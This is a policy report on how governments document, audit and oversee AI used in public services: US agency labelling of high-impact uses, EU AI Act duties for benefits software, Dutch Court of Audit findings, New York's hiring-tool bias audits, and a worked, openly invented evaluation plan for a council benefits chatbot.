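The changes at Energy and the EPA look suspicious because of their timing. As the deadline approached, an agency with an unfinished high-impact use could complete the practices, stop using the AI, obtain a waiver or decide that the use had never been high-impact. The last option took the least work. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly certification, whereas M-25-21 does not expressly require even a written explanation for removing the high-impact label from a use outside the 15 presumed categories. Waivers are rare, which is consistent with agencies removing labels to avoid the work, but also with most agencies not needing waivers.

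Energy may have removed the high-impact label because it was a mistake. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents, and if nobody's rights or safety depend on its output, Energy was right to remove the label. Keeping it would have obliged the laboratory to consider appeals for people affected by its drafts, and taken reviewers' time away from more dangerous tools. A small number of high-impact labels does not prove evasion either. FedScoop found that only one of at least 16 IRS uses involving information technology in the Treasury's inventory had the label, which is plausible if most of them help staff run computer systems.

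The Department of Energy's change was probably correct for ordinary office work. The EPA's change is harder to judge without knowing which decisions depend on its records system. Each agency could have shown whether its change was justified by publishing a few sentences on how staff use the output and why the first label was wrong.

A general assistant's uses can change without any change to the software. Staff at Oak Ridge could start using Copilot to rank job applicants, and screening for federal jobs is on OMB's list. Something similar seems to have happened at Veterans Affairs. According to FedScoop, the department's inspector general was concerned that leaders, in emphasising the removal of barriers to innovation, did not acknowledge the "high-impact use of AI chat tools" by staff, and that risk management was insufficient as a result. An agency should therefore classify each use rather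 than the whole product. It could approve an assistant for drafting and summarising, forbid its use for hiring or medical decisions, and check the logs to see whether staff comply.

Agencies can also measure whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. Suppose a fraud program checks 10,000 loans and flags 500. Staff then investigate 400 of the flagged loans and 95 of the other 9,500, so a flagged borrower has an 80% chance of being investigated and anyone else has a 1% chance. The program largely determines who is investigated, even if staff make every final finding of fraud. If staff investigated 3% of flagged loans and 2% of the rest, managers would have a much better case that the program was not a principal basis. Staff might have chosen many of the same loans without the program, so the agency should also ask them to select cases from a random sample with the flags hidden.

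## The EU AI Act's documents for public authorities

The European Union's AI Act gives the larger share of the paperwork to the provider, whereas in the United States most of the paperwork for a high-impact use of AI falls on the agency. The Act was adopted in 2024 and is binding in every member state, but its rules for software that assesses people's eligibility for benefits do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

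Suppose a company sells a benefits office a program that reads applications for unemployment benefit. The program works out whether each applicant qualifies, for how long and for how much, and recommends a decision to a caseworker. The European Commission's guidance page *Essential Services* classes such a program as "high-risk", the Act's term for AI that needs the full set of documents.

### Which benefits software is high-risk

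Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 5(a) covers deciding who gets essential public benefits and services. The unemployment program counts as high-risk even though a caseworker makes the decision. Software that flags applications for possible fraud also does, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. Amsterdam's Smart Check would have been high-risk for this reason.

The European Commission classifies chatbots by what they contribute to the decision. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk, while one that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. The Commission's examples for benefits do not include a chatbot that answers claimants' questions. It puts a comparable assistant for loan applicants outside the high-risk category because the assistant takes no part in the credit assessment. The same reasoning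 would probably exclude a benefits assistant that only explains the rules, but not one that evaluates whether a user qualifies.

A listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
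- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their characteristics or behaviour. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

The European Commission had to publish guidelines on these conditions by 2 February 2026. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the draft interprets all four conditions narrowly and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a human reviewer. But if a system meets one of the conditions, the provider does not also have to show that the system poses no significant risk.

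This could exempt some tools that affect decisions. The Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But an office that buys a summariser probably wants its staff to read less. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers such summarisers.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system, and national supervisors can ask to see them. The Commission had proposed that providers claiming an exemption should no longer have to register their systems in the EU's public database. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, reports that this proposal was dropped in the negotiations, but that the registration form lost two fields, including the short summary of why the system is not high-risk. The public will see which condition the provider relies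 on but not its reasons. American agencies, by contrast, must publish a justification when they decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact.

### What the provider writes

The provider of the unemployment program must complete its technical documentation before the program goes on sale. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the program's design, training data, choice of performance measures, risk management and plan for monitoring the program in use. It must also contain the test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign.

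Article 9 of the AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The provider therefore has to set its pass marks before it sees the results, which the American, British and Canadian rules do not require.

For example, the provider might require strong evidence that the program wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of eligible applicants. It could test the program on 300 eligible applicants and pass it only if it wrongly rejects eight or fewer (2.7%). A program with a true rate of 5% would pass this test only about 3% of the time. If the test allowed 15 wrong rejections, exactly 5% of the sample, the same program would pass about half the time, so a pass would be much weaker evidence.

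The Act lets the provider set the numbers, as long as they are "appropriate" to the program's purpose. Article 15 likewise requires an appropriate level of accuracy, resilience to errors and protection against attacks, without giving figures. A provider could comply with the rule on timing by setting a lenient pass mark in advance, though a supervisor could still challenge the mark as inappropriate.

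The benefits office receives a second document, the instructions for use. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a model card for the office, but unlike the voluntary kind, it has compulsory contents. Article 13 requires the provider to describe:

- the program's intended purpose and its accuracy, including the measures used
- known circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm
- its performance for particular groups and details of its data, when appropriate
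- the human oversight it needs, and how staff should interpret its output
- planned changes, maintenance and, where relevant, how to keep its logs.

The declared accuracy may not hold in every office. Suppose the program is right for 96% of employees and 80% of self-employed people, and 5% of the provider's test cases are self-employed. The provider can truthfully declare 95% accuracy. In an office where 30% of applicants are self-employed, accuracy would be about 91%, so the error rate would rise from 4.8% to 8.8%. The office could work this out if the instructions included separate results for self-employed people, but the Act requires such results only "when appropriate", so a provider could argue that it doesn't have to include them.

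### A declaration signed by the provider

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Some high-risk systems, such as certain products and biometric systems, may need an outside certifier. For benefits software, Article 43 leaves the assessment to the provider. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity, for which it takes sole responsibility, and applies the CE mark. The mark on benefits software therefore does not mean that anyone outside the company has tested it.

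Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than outside certification, and the company knows its own program best. But the company also wants to sell the program, and the Act does not require the assessors to be independent of the developers. American agencies at least need a reviewer who did not help develop the AI. National supervisors can demand the file and take action against the provider, but by then the program may already have rejected eligible people.

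The provider also decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and Article 9 requires it to reduce them until they are. The provider does not bear these risks in the way an applicant for benefits does. In the United States, an official at the agency must sign to accept them, but the AI Act does not require anyone at the benefits office to do so.

### What the office never receives

The Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years, but it gives customers such as the office no general right to see it.

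| Document | Who prepares it | Does the office have it? | What can the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test reports | Provider | Only if the provider agrees | Nothing |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Yes | The instructions |
| Declaration of conformity | Provider, which signs it | Yes | A copy |
| Rights impact assessment | Benefits office | Yes | A summary |
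| Registration of the office's use | Benefits office | Yes | The entry |

The last column describes what the EU database should contain for a benefits system once providers and offices register. Entries for police and migration systems reveal less.

The office receives the accuracy figure without the test reports behind it, so it can't check whether the provider tested enough self-employed people or how it counted borderline cases. Companies have some reason to keep parts of the file confidential, such as design details that would help a competitor. That reason is weaker for test results when the customer will use the program to decide people's income. The office can ask for the reports in its contract, along with the right to show them to an independent auditor.

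A body that protects fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, can obtain documents that it needs for its work. Under the amended Article 77, it requests them from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI systems. The regulator must get the documents from the provider or the benefits office if necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore have a better chance of getting the file examined by complaining to the equality body than by asking the benefits office.

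### What the office must do

Article 26 requires the office to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the office controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the program, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the program if it has reason to think that following the instructions may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. The office must tell people affected by the decisions that it uses the program.

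Article 26 does not expressly require the office to test the program on its own cases. This is a serious omission, because only the office has a representative sample of its applicants. American agencies must at least test high-impact AI before they use it.

The office also needs a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the program. The European Commission's *Article 27* page gives the six required parts:

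- the office's process and how the program fits into it
- how long and how often the office will use the program
- the kinds of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how staff will oversee the program
- what the office will do if harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

For the unemployment program, the fourth part might identify seasonal workers, whose many short contracts could cause errors in the software's decisions. The sixth part could explain how a seasonal worker gets money for rent while staff reconsider a wrong refusal.

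But the office can complete all six parts without comparing the program with its caseworkers, considering a different solution or setting an error rate at which it would refuse to go ahead. Article 27 does not require an independent reviewer either. The office must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but does not need its approval. In similar cases, the office can rely on an earlier assessment or on one carried out by the provider, which may know little about the office's applicants.

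*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether this model adequately protects people, and argues that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities can scrutinise a system more rigorously before deployment. The provider's duties, by contrast, are fully harmonised so that companies can sell the same system across the EU. A government that wants stronger checks could therefore require its benefits offices to run their own tests and name an official who accepts the remaining risks.

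Finally, under Article 49 the office must register its use of the program in the EU database, with a summary of the impact assessment. The office must not use the program if the provider has not registered it. In May 2026, Data Protection Report described the database as not yet available.

### When an office becomes the provider

An office that develops its own program and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer. Amsterdam would have been in this position with Smart Check. It would have had the whole technical file, but it would also have assessed its own work and signed its own declaration.

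An office can also become a provider without meaning to. If it buys a general assistant and instructs it to assess eligibility, it changes the assistant's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then share enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The office would struggle to write its own technical documentation without that help, so it should read the supplier's terms before changing the assistant's instructions.

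### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for benefits software were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form for their technical documentation. It allows an office to include parts of its data protection impact assessment in its rights assessment, or refer to them, so that it doesn't have to describe the same risk twice. It also requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

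Another change could improve bias testing. Previously, the Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers. Amsterdam compared results by nationality, which cannot show how a program treats Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent. An office that wants to test for this must first establish that other data would not be enough, then protect the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias. The new permission does not require any office to run such a test.

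Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a compliance vendor's guide written when the August 2026 deadline still stood, reported that the Commission's AI Office had not yet published the official template for the rights assessment. The July amendment again instructed the AI Office to develop it. A public authority can start the assessment without the template because Article 27 already lists the contents.

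The technical standards are late too. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, and a provider that follows the finished versions will be legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. In May 2026, according to Data Protection Report, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for comment, but most of the standards were still in preparation.

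### Was the delay justified?

The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) gives Parliament's reasons for the delay. The standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all late. Parliament concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The company selling the unemployment program might have paid for one conformity assessment in 2026 and another when the standards appeared. In a country without a working regulator, the benefits office would have had nowhere to send its rights assessment.

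However, benefits offices can keep using such programs, and applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Many will wait even longer, because systems already on the market before December 2027 get a grace period unless their design changes significantly. According to the Council of the European Union's document, once one copy is lawfully on the market, the grace period covers every copy of the same type and model. If the company first sells its program in November 2027, another office could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 without the new documents. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030. The amendment kept that date but gave companies 16 more months to launch systems that qualify, so they have a reason to launch before the rules begin.

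The case for delay is stronger for the provider's duties than for the office's, because a company needs to know how to demonstrate accuracy before it signs a declaration. An office can list the people its program affects and arrange a complaints procedure without a technical standard. Parliament and the Council could have kept the earlier date for those parts of the rights assessment and added the parts that depend on the provider's instructions later. Data protection law may already require an impact assessment for the unemployment program, and the office could cover the six points of Article 27 at the same time.

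## What auditors found: the Dutch Court of Audit and New York City's hiring-tool law

The EU AI Act lets a company that sells benefits software assess its own product. Such self-assessment lacks an independent check on whether a system's safeguards exist and work, which outside auditors are supposed to provide. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and reports to parliament, began testing individual government algorithms in 2022. New York City has enforced a requirement for yearly outside audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Its law covers employers, not public services, but it is the best-documented example of a compulsory algorithm audit.

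### How the Court of Audit tests an algorithm

The Dutch government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in 2021 in consultation with government bodies. It then applied the requirements to nine algorithms, as the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains. The full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), published under the Court's Dutch name, groups them under governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical principles such as fairness run through all four. Each requirement pairs a risk with a question, for example:

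- Has the organisation set a goal for the algorithm, and does it monitor the results?
- Does it compare what goes into the algorithm with what comes out?
- Has it made sure that neither the model nor the data is biased?
- Does it change an employee's access rights when that person leaves or moves to another job?
- Does it keep a log that shows when someone changed the algorithm?

The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk and to supply documents as proof, and they interviewed staff. They rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then judged the risk that remained. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or another measure justified a lower rating. At least two auditors made each assessment, and the organisation could respond with more documents before the team settled the result. An algorithm failed if a high risk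 remained on any of the most important points.

### Three passes and six failures

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Pass | |
| Fine collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Pass | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Pass | |
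| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of firms' applications for Covid support | Fail | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Fail | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Fail | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Fail | No bias check or privacy assessment, weak IT controls |
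| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Fail | Unclear agreements with its supplier, weak IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Fail | Cannot verify its supplier's algorithm, no privacy assessment |

The Court chose algorithms with large effects and a high risk of careless use, so its finding that three of nine passed cannot be generalized to the whole government. All three that passed were technically simple, and the two complex ones, for passport photos and crime prediction, failed.

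The most common failure was weak control over access, a problem that has little to do with AI. Six organisations did not know whether only authorised employees could access or change the algorithm and its data. At the Social Insurance Bank, someone whose access rights should have been revoked could change how the program assesses pensions. None of the nine sections proposed for a model card covers access rights, because the office using the model sets them.

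The passport office had outsourced its algorithm under a contract with no clear terms about how the algorithm should work. As a result, the office did not know which features of a photo the algorithm used, so it could not tell whether the algorithm still worked or whether it rejected people of some nationalities more often.

Most of the organisations had not checked for bias, so the Court could not rule it out, though this does not mean it found any. The Enterprise Agency used past experience to improve its algorithm but never analysed the differences between what firms applied for and what it awarded, so it could not tell whether its decisions were right.

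The same question remains open for the three algorithms that passed, because the Court judged safeguards and did not measure error rates on its own test cases. The driver testing office may have good access controls and a clear goal and still wrongly declare some people unfit to drive. An agency that wants to know how often this happens needs an evaluation profile as well as an audit.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also has no power to switch an algorithm off. After the audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked information and privacy officers in government whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed them. Their answers satisfied her. Several organisations disputed the Court's conclusions. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not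 meet basic requirements* (2022).

The Court does not assume that it is always safer to stop using a model. It had wanted to examine the tax office's risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, but the office had stopped using it in July 2020. The Court pointed out that the office now needed more staff to check applications. That is a real drawback, but how much it matters depends on whether the model had picked the right applications. There is little reason to think it had, because it treated foreign nationality as a risk.

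### What organisations reported in 2024

The Court next asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they used or had tried. Its *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) counts 433, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations. One possible reason, according to the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), is that nobody had set goals in advance.

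Organisations reported a risk assessment for 46% of systems and none for 28%, and for the other 26% the answer was unknown. The most quoted finding, that more than half of the systems had no risk assessment, counts the unknown cases as having none, though some may have had one. More worryingly, a third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk had no assessment.

Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the public Algorithm Register. Many of the rest were experiments or no longer in use, and not every system has to be registered. But even if all 22 were in use, 98 of the 120 systems then operating would have been missing from the register.

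All these figures come from the organisations, and the Court did not check them. Ewout Irrgang, its vice-president, warned that organisations have an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk, because they then avoid the AI Act's stricter requirements. They classified only 30 systems as high risk, and a survey can't show whether that number is too low. To find out, someone would have to sample the systems labelled minimal risk and look at how staff use them.

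### The police number-plate system in 2026

The Court has examined algorithms every year since 2022 as part of its annual audits. In May 2026 it reported on iTrechter, which the police use to analyse data from sensors such as motorway cameras that read number plates. The software compares passing cars with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car matches a profile, officers decide whether to act.

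The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks and concludes that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run longer than a year. Officers and the people who build the profiles meet often and correct mistakes quickly.

But the police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires for iTrechter, and four years earlier they had not done one for the crime-prediction system either. They also did not track what happened after a match with one of the motorway team's profiles, so nobody can calculate how many drivers they stopped for nothing or tell whether the profiles work better than an experienced officer's judgement.

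The Dutch lower house's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains the Court's replies to members of parliament who asked for more detail. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can arise through proxies. Every profile had a clear purpose, but for about half of those examined the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. A prosecutor had to approve these profiles too, so approval alone was weak evidence that anyone had considered whether the data were necessary.

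The Court also asked for improvements to an algorithm that Customs uses for export controls, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BHO*.

### New York's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 takes a narrower approach. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The audit centres on one number, the impact ratio:

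impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often.

In this invented example, a tool chooses which of 900 applicants get an interview.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

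A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Black women fall well below that here. Comparing only men and women would hide this, because the ratio for women overall is 0.86. The city therefore requires results for combinations of sex and ethnicity, much as the original proposal for model cards did. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

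The ratio is easy to calculate and needs no information about who would have done the job well, which is also its main weakness. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group, and a ratio of 0.60 does not show whether the tool overlooked good candidates. Small groups can also distort the ratio. If the table also had a group of ten applicants and the tool selected seven of them, the ratio for white men would drop to 0.71. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

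Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

In a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Each of the 373 employers with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers could not tell which from the outside.

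Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. This may be because hiring tools are fairer than critics fear, but employers with bad results also had the strongest reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. A vendor's guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according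 to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often do not know that a tool screened them, so they are unlikely to complain.

The law remains in force, and the city has promised improvements. DLA Piper advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The Comptroller has since found a similar weakness in how the city manages its own AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

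### What an auditor can check

A model card or impact assessment states what its writer believes or wants readers to believe. An auditor can check many of its claims against evidence that ordinary work produces.

| Claim in a document | Evidence an auditor can request | What the Dutch Court found |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff can change the program | Access rights, the current staff list and the log of changes | Six of nine organisations could not show this |
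| The supplier keeps the program working properly | The contract and monitoring results | The passport office could not verify it |
| The program processes every application | The number of cases going in and coming out | Some organisations relied on the absence of error messages |
| The program treats groups equally | Outcomes for each group in a sample of cases | Most organisations had not checked |
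| Officers use their own judgement on each match | Records of what officers did after each match | The police did not track this for the motorway team |

Some of these checks are simple. If a program for processing benefits receives 100,000 applications and issues 99,940 decisions, 60 people have no decision and may never get one, even if the program reported no error. To test whether a manager approves every change to the program, an auditor can draw 50 changes at random from the log and ask for each approval. If 10% of all changes lacked approval, the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 0.5%.

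Interviews also revealed that some developers work apart from the rest of the organisation, according to van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. Information about the developers' modelling choices does not reach lawyers and managers in a form they can act on, so a manager may sign an accurate description of a system without understanding it.

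### Who pays the auditor

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) notes that the Court can insist on seeing this evidence because it is independent of the ministries and has special legal powers. The organisations it audits do not hire it and cannot replace it. In New York, by contrast, the employer or the tool's supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor. Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in either company, but it lets those companies pay for the audit.

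ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, has reported on the same conflict of interest in cloud security. Companies pay the outside assessors who check their cloud services for the US government, so an assessor known for failing clients may lose business. Paid assessments can still be worth something, since assessors have reputations to protect and companies also pay for their own financial audits. But an official who receives a clean report should ask who chose the assessor, what the assessor could not see, and whether an earlier assessor reached a different conclusion.

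Evidence from another field suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Repeating a smoke measurement is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether an AI system is fair. Still, a government could copy the arrangement by charging suppliers a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

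The British government has started with the auditors' skills and standards. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 acknowledged that buyers can't easily judge the quality of an assessment and that assessors often can't get the information they need. The government judged it too early to accredit assessors formally while standards were still developing. Instead, it promised to convene a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information companies should share. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assessment methods, with bids planned for spring 2026.

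This order makes sense because there are so few standards for accrediting assessors. But the measures are voluntary, and a company could keep hiring the least demanding assessor. A public agency can act before the profession matures by choosing and paying the assessor itself, and by requiring access to logs and test results in the supplier's contract.

### Is documentation a paper exercise?

Critics argue that this paperwork rewards organisations for completing forms. Staff learn which answers satisfy a reviewer, and a completed file gives managers more confidence than it should. New York's employers can meet the audit requirement without making a biased tool any fairer. The paperwork also takes people away from working on the systems themselves. van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen mention one Dutch organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments. It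 is unlikely that each one got much thought.

The police audit supports part of this criticism. iTrechter lacked the compulsory privacy assessment, but a prosecutor reviewed every profile. Some profiles still had no justification for the data, so a reader who checked only for the assessment or only for the prosecutor's approval would have misjudged the system's privacy safeguards.

Auditors reply that they need a written claim to test. If an organisation never recorded what its algorithm was meant to achieve, nobody can show that it failed. The passport office had too little paperwork to question its supplier. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work for the Court, report that after audits, organisations made "significant leaps" in documenting their use of data. They also quote a colleague who warned that no two systems are the same and that auditors may have to adapt the framework to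 each one.

A critic could fairly object that a paper exercise would also produce better documentation, and that the Court has not shown that citizens now receive fewer wrong decisions. The auditors' reply is strongest where a document contains claims that could prove false, such as an error rate, a list of people with access or a date for fixing a fault. An auditor cannot test a statement like "We take fairness seriously". The team with fifty unfinished assessments could begin with the systems that can stop someone's income, and write down a few claims about each that an outsider could check.

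## A worked set of documents for a benefits assistant

Suppose a council wants to write checkable claims about a new assistant on its housing-benefit page. Claimants type questions in English or Polish, and the assistant answers from the council's guidance. It also reads the payslips and tenancy agreements they upload and pre-fills the claim form. The claimant checks and submits the form, and a caseworker decides the claim. A large vendor makes the language model, but the council buys it through a reseller, which adds a content filter and the software that searches the guidance.

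The council, the service, the pass marks and the results are all invented. Another office would need numbers that suit its own claimants and staff.

### The evaluation profile

The council writes this profile before it tests the final version. A "case" is one enquiry, from the first question to the last box the assistant fills in.

| Field | Entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer housing-benefit questions and pre-fill forms. Never decide a claim or discourage anyone from applying | Markers need to know what counts as a failure |
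| Version | Build 2.3: the vendor's model of 3 February 2027, the reseller's filter 1.8, and the council's instructions and guidance of 22 February | The results apply only to this combination |
| Human baseline | Telephone staff got 12 of 300 enquiries wrong (4%), 3 of them seriously | It shows what claimants get now |
| Origin of cases | A random 300 of last year's English enquiries, without personal details, plus 100 hard cases from caseworkers and welfare advisers | Random cases give an error rate, and hard cases expose rare dangers |
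| Error classes | Serious: could cost someone benefit, put them in debt or expose their data. Moderate: wastes their time. Minor: clumsy wording | A single total can hide the worst errors |
| Pass marks | Random cases: no serious errors, and at most six serious or moderate ones. Hard cases: no serious errors in three attempts at each | A worse result blocks the launch |
| Languages and groups | 370 English and 370 Polish cases. No launch in Polish if it does clearly worse | An average can hide a group that gets poor answers |
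| Test with caseworkers | 20 caseworkers process fictional claims, some with planted errors | Staff may trust a neatly completed form too much |
| Stop conditions | A leak of personal data, two serious errors with the same cause, or an unannounced change of model | The duty manager can switch to the ordinary form without calling a meeting |
| Not measured | Whether people give up before applying | The approving official should know about the gaps |

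The vendor and the reseller see none of the test cases. TAIRC points out that US purchasing guidance calls for the same precaution in ongoing independent evaluation. NIST also withholds its test data from models in an evaluation programme it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### What 300 cases can show

In the test, two caseworkers mark each answer separately. They find no serious errors and six moderate ones in the 300 random cases, so the assistant narrowly passes.

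As with the hospital's 300 summaries, a sample without a serious error lets the council be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no serious errors in 300 cases only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The markers found six moderate errors, a rate of 2%. The council can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3.9%, because at that rate six or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. It set its limit at six because it wanted good evidence that the assistant gets fewer than 4% of cases wrong, the rate it measured for telephone staff.

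This does not prove that the assistant is better than the staff, because the staff's 4% also comes from a sample and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

Both limits depend on assumptions:

- The 300 cases are a random sample of what claimants will ask. People may put different questions to a chatbot than to a person on the telephone, so the council should draw a new sample from real use soon after launch.
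- The cases are independent. If 300 enquiries came from only 60 claimants, one unusual household could account for several errors, and the sample would contain less information than its size suggests. NIST has found that generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for such grouping, often quantify the uncertainty in language model tests more precisely than current techniques.
- The markers catch every error. If they miss one serious error in ten, a clean result supports a limit of about 1.1% instead of 1%.

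A pass mark of zero also rejects many good systems. An assistant with a true serious-error rate of 0.2% would have a 55% chance of completing 300 cases without one. With 473 cases, the council could allow one serious error and still keep the limit at 1%, and the same assistant would pass about 76% of the time. The extra 173 cases would mostly protect the supplier from bad luck, so the council could reasonably ask the supplier to pay for them.

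Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass. An assistant with a true serious-error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts on fresh cases. If the team reuses the old cases after fixing the errors in them, a pass is very little evidence that the true rate is low. The council therefore allows one retest, on new cases, before the project must ask the official again for permission to continue.

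### Comparing two languages

Only about one enquiry in ten is in Polish, so a random 300 would contain about 30 of them, far too few for a comparison. The council wants to be able to detect a gap as large as 2% of answers wrong in English and 6% in Polish. The usual formula gives the number of cases for each language:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 370.

The 1.96 means the council accepts a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of finding a gap of this size if it exists. The formula assumes separate random samples for the two languages. With only 100 cases per language, the council would miss the gap about 70% of the time and could then truthfully report "no significant difference".

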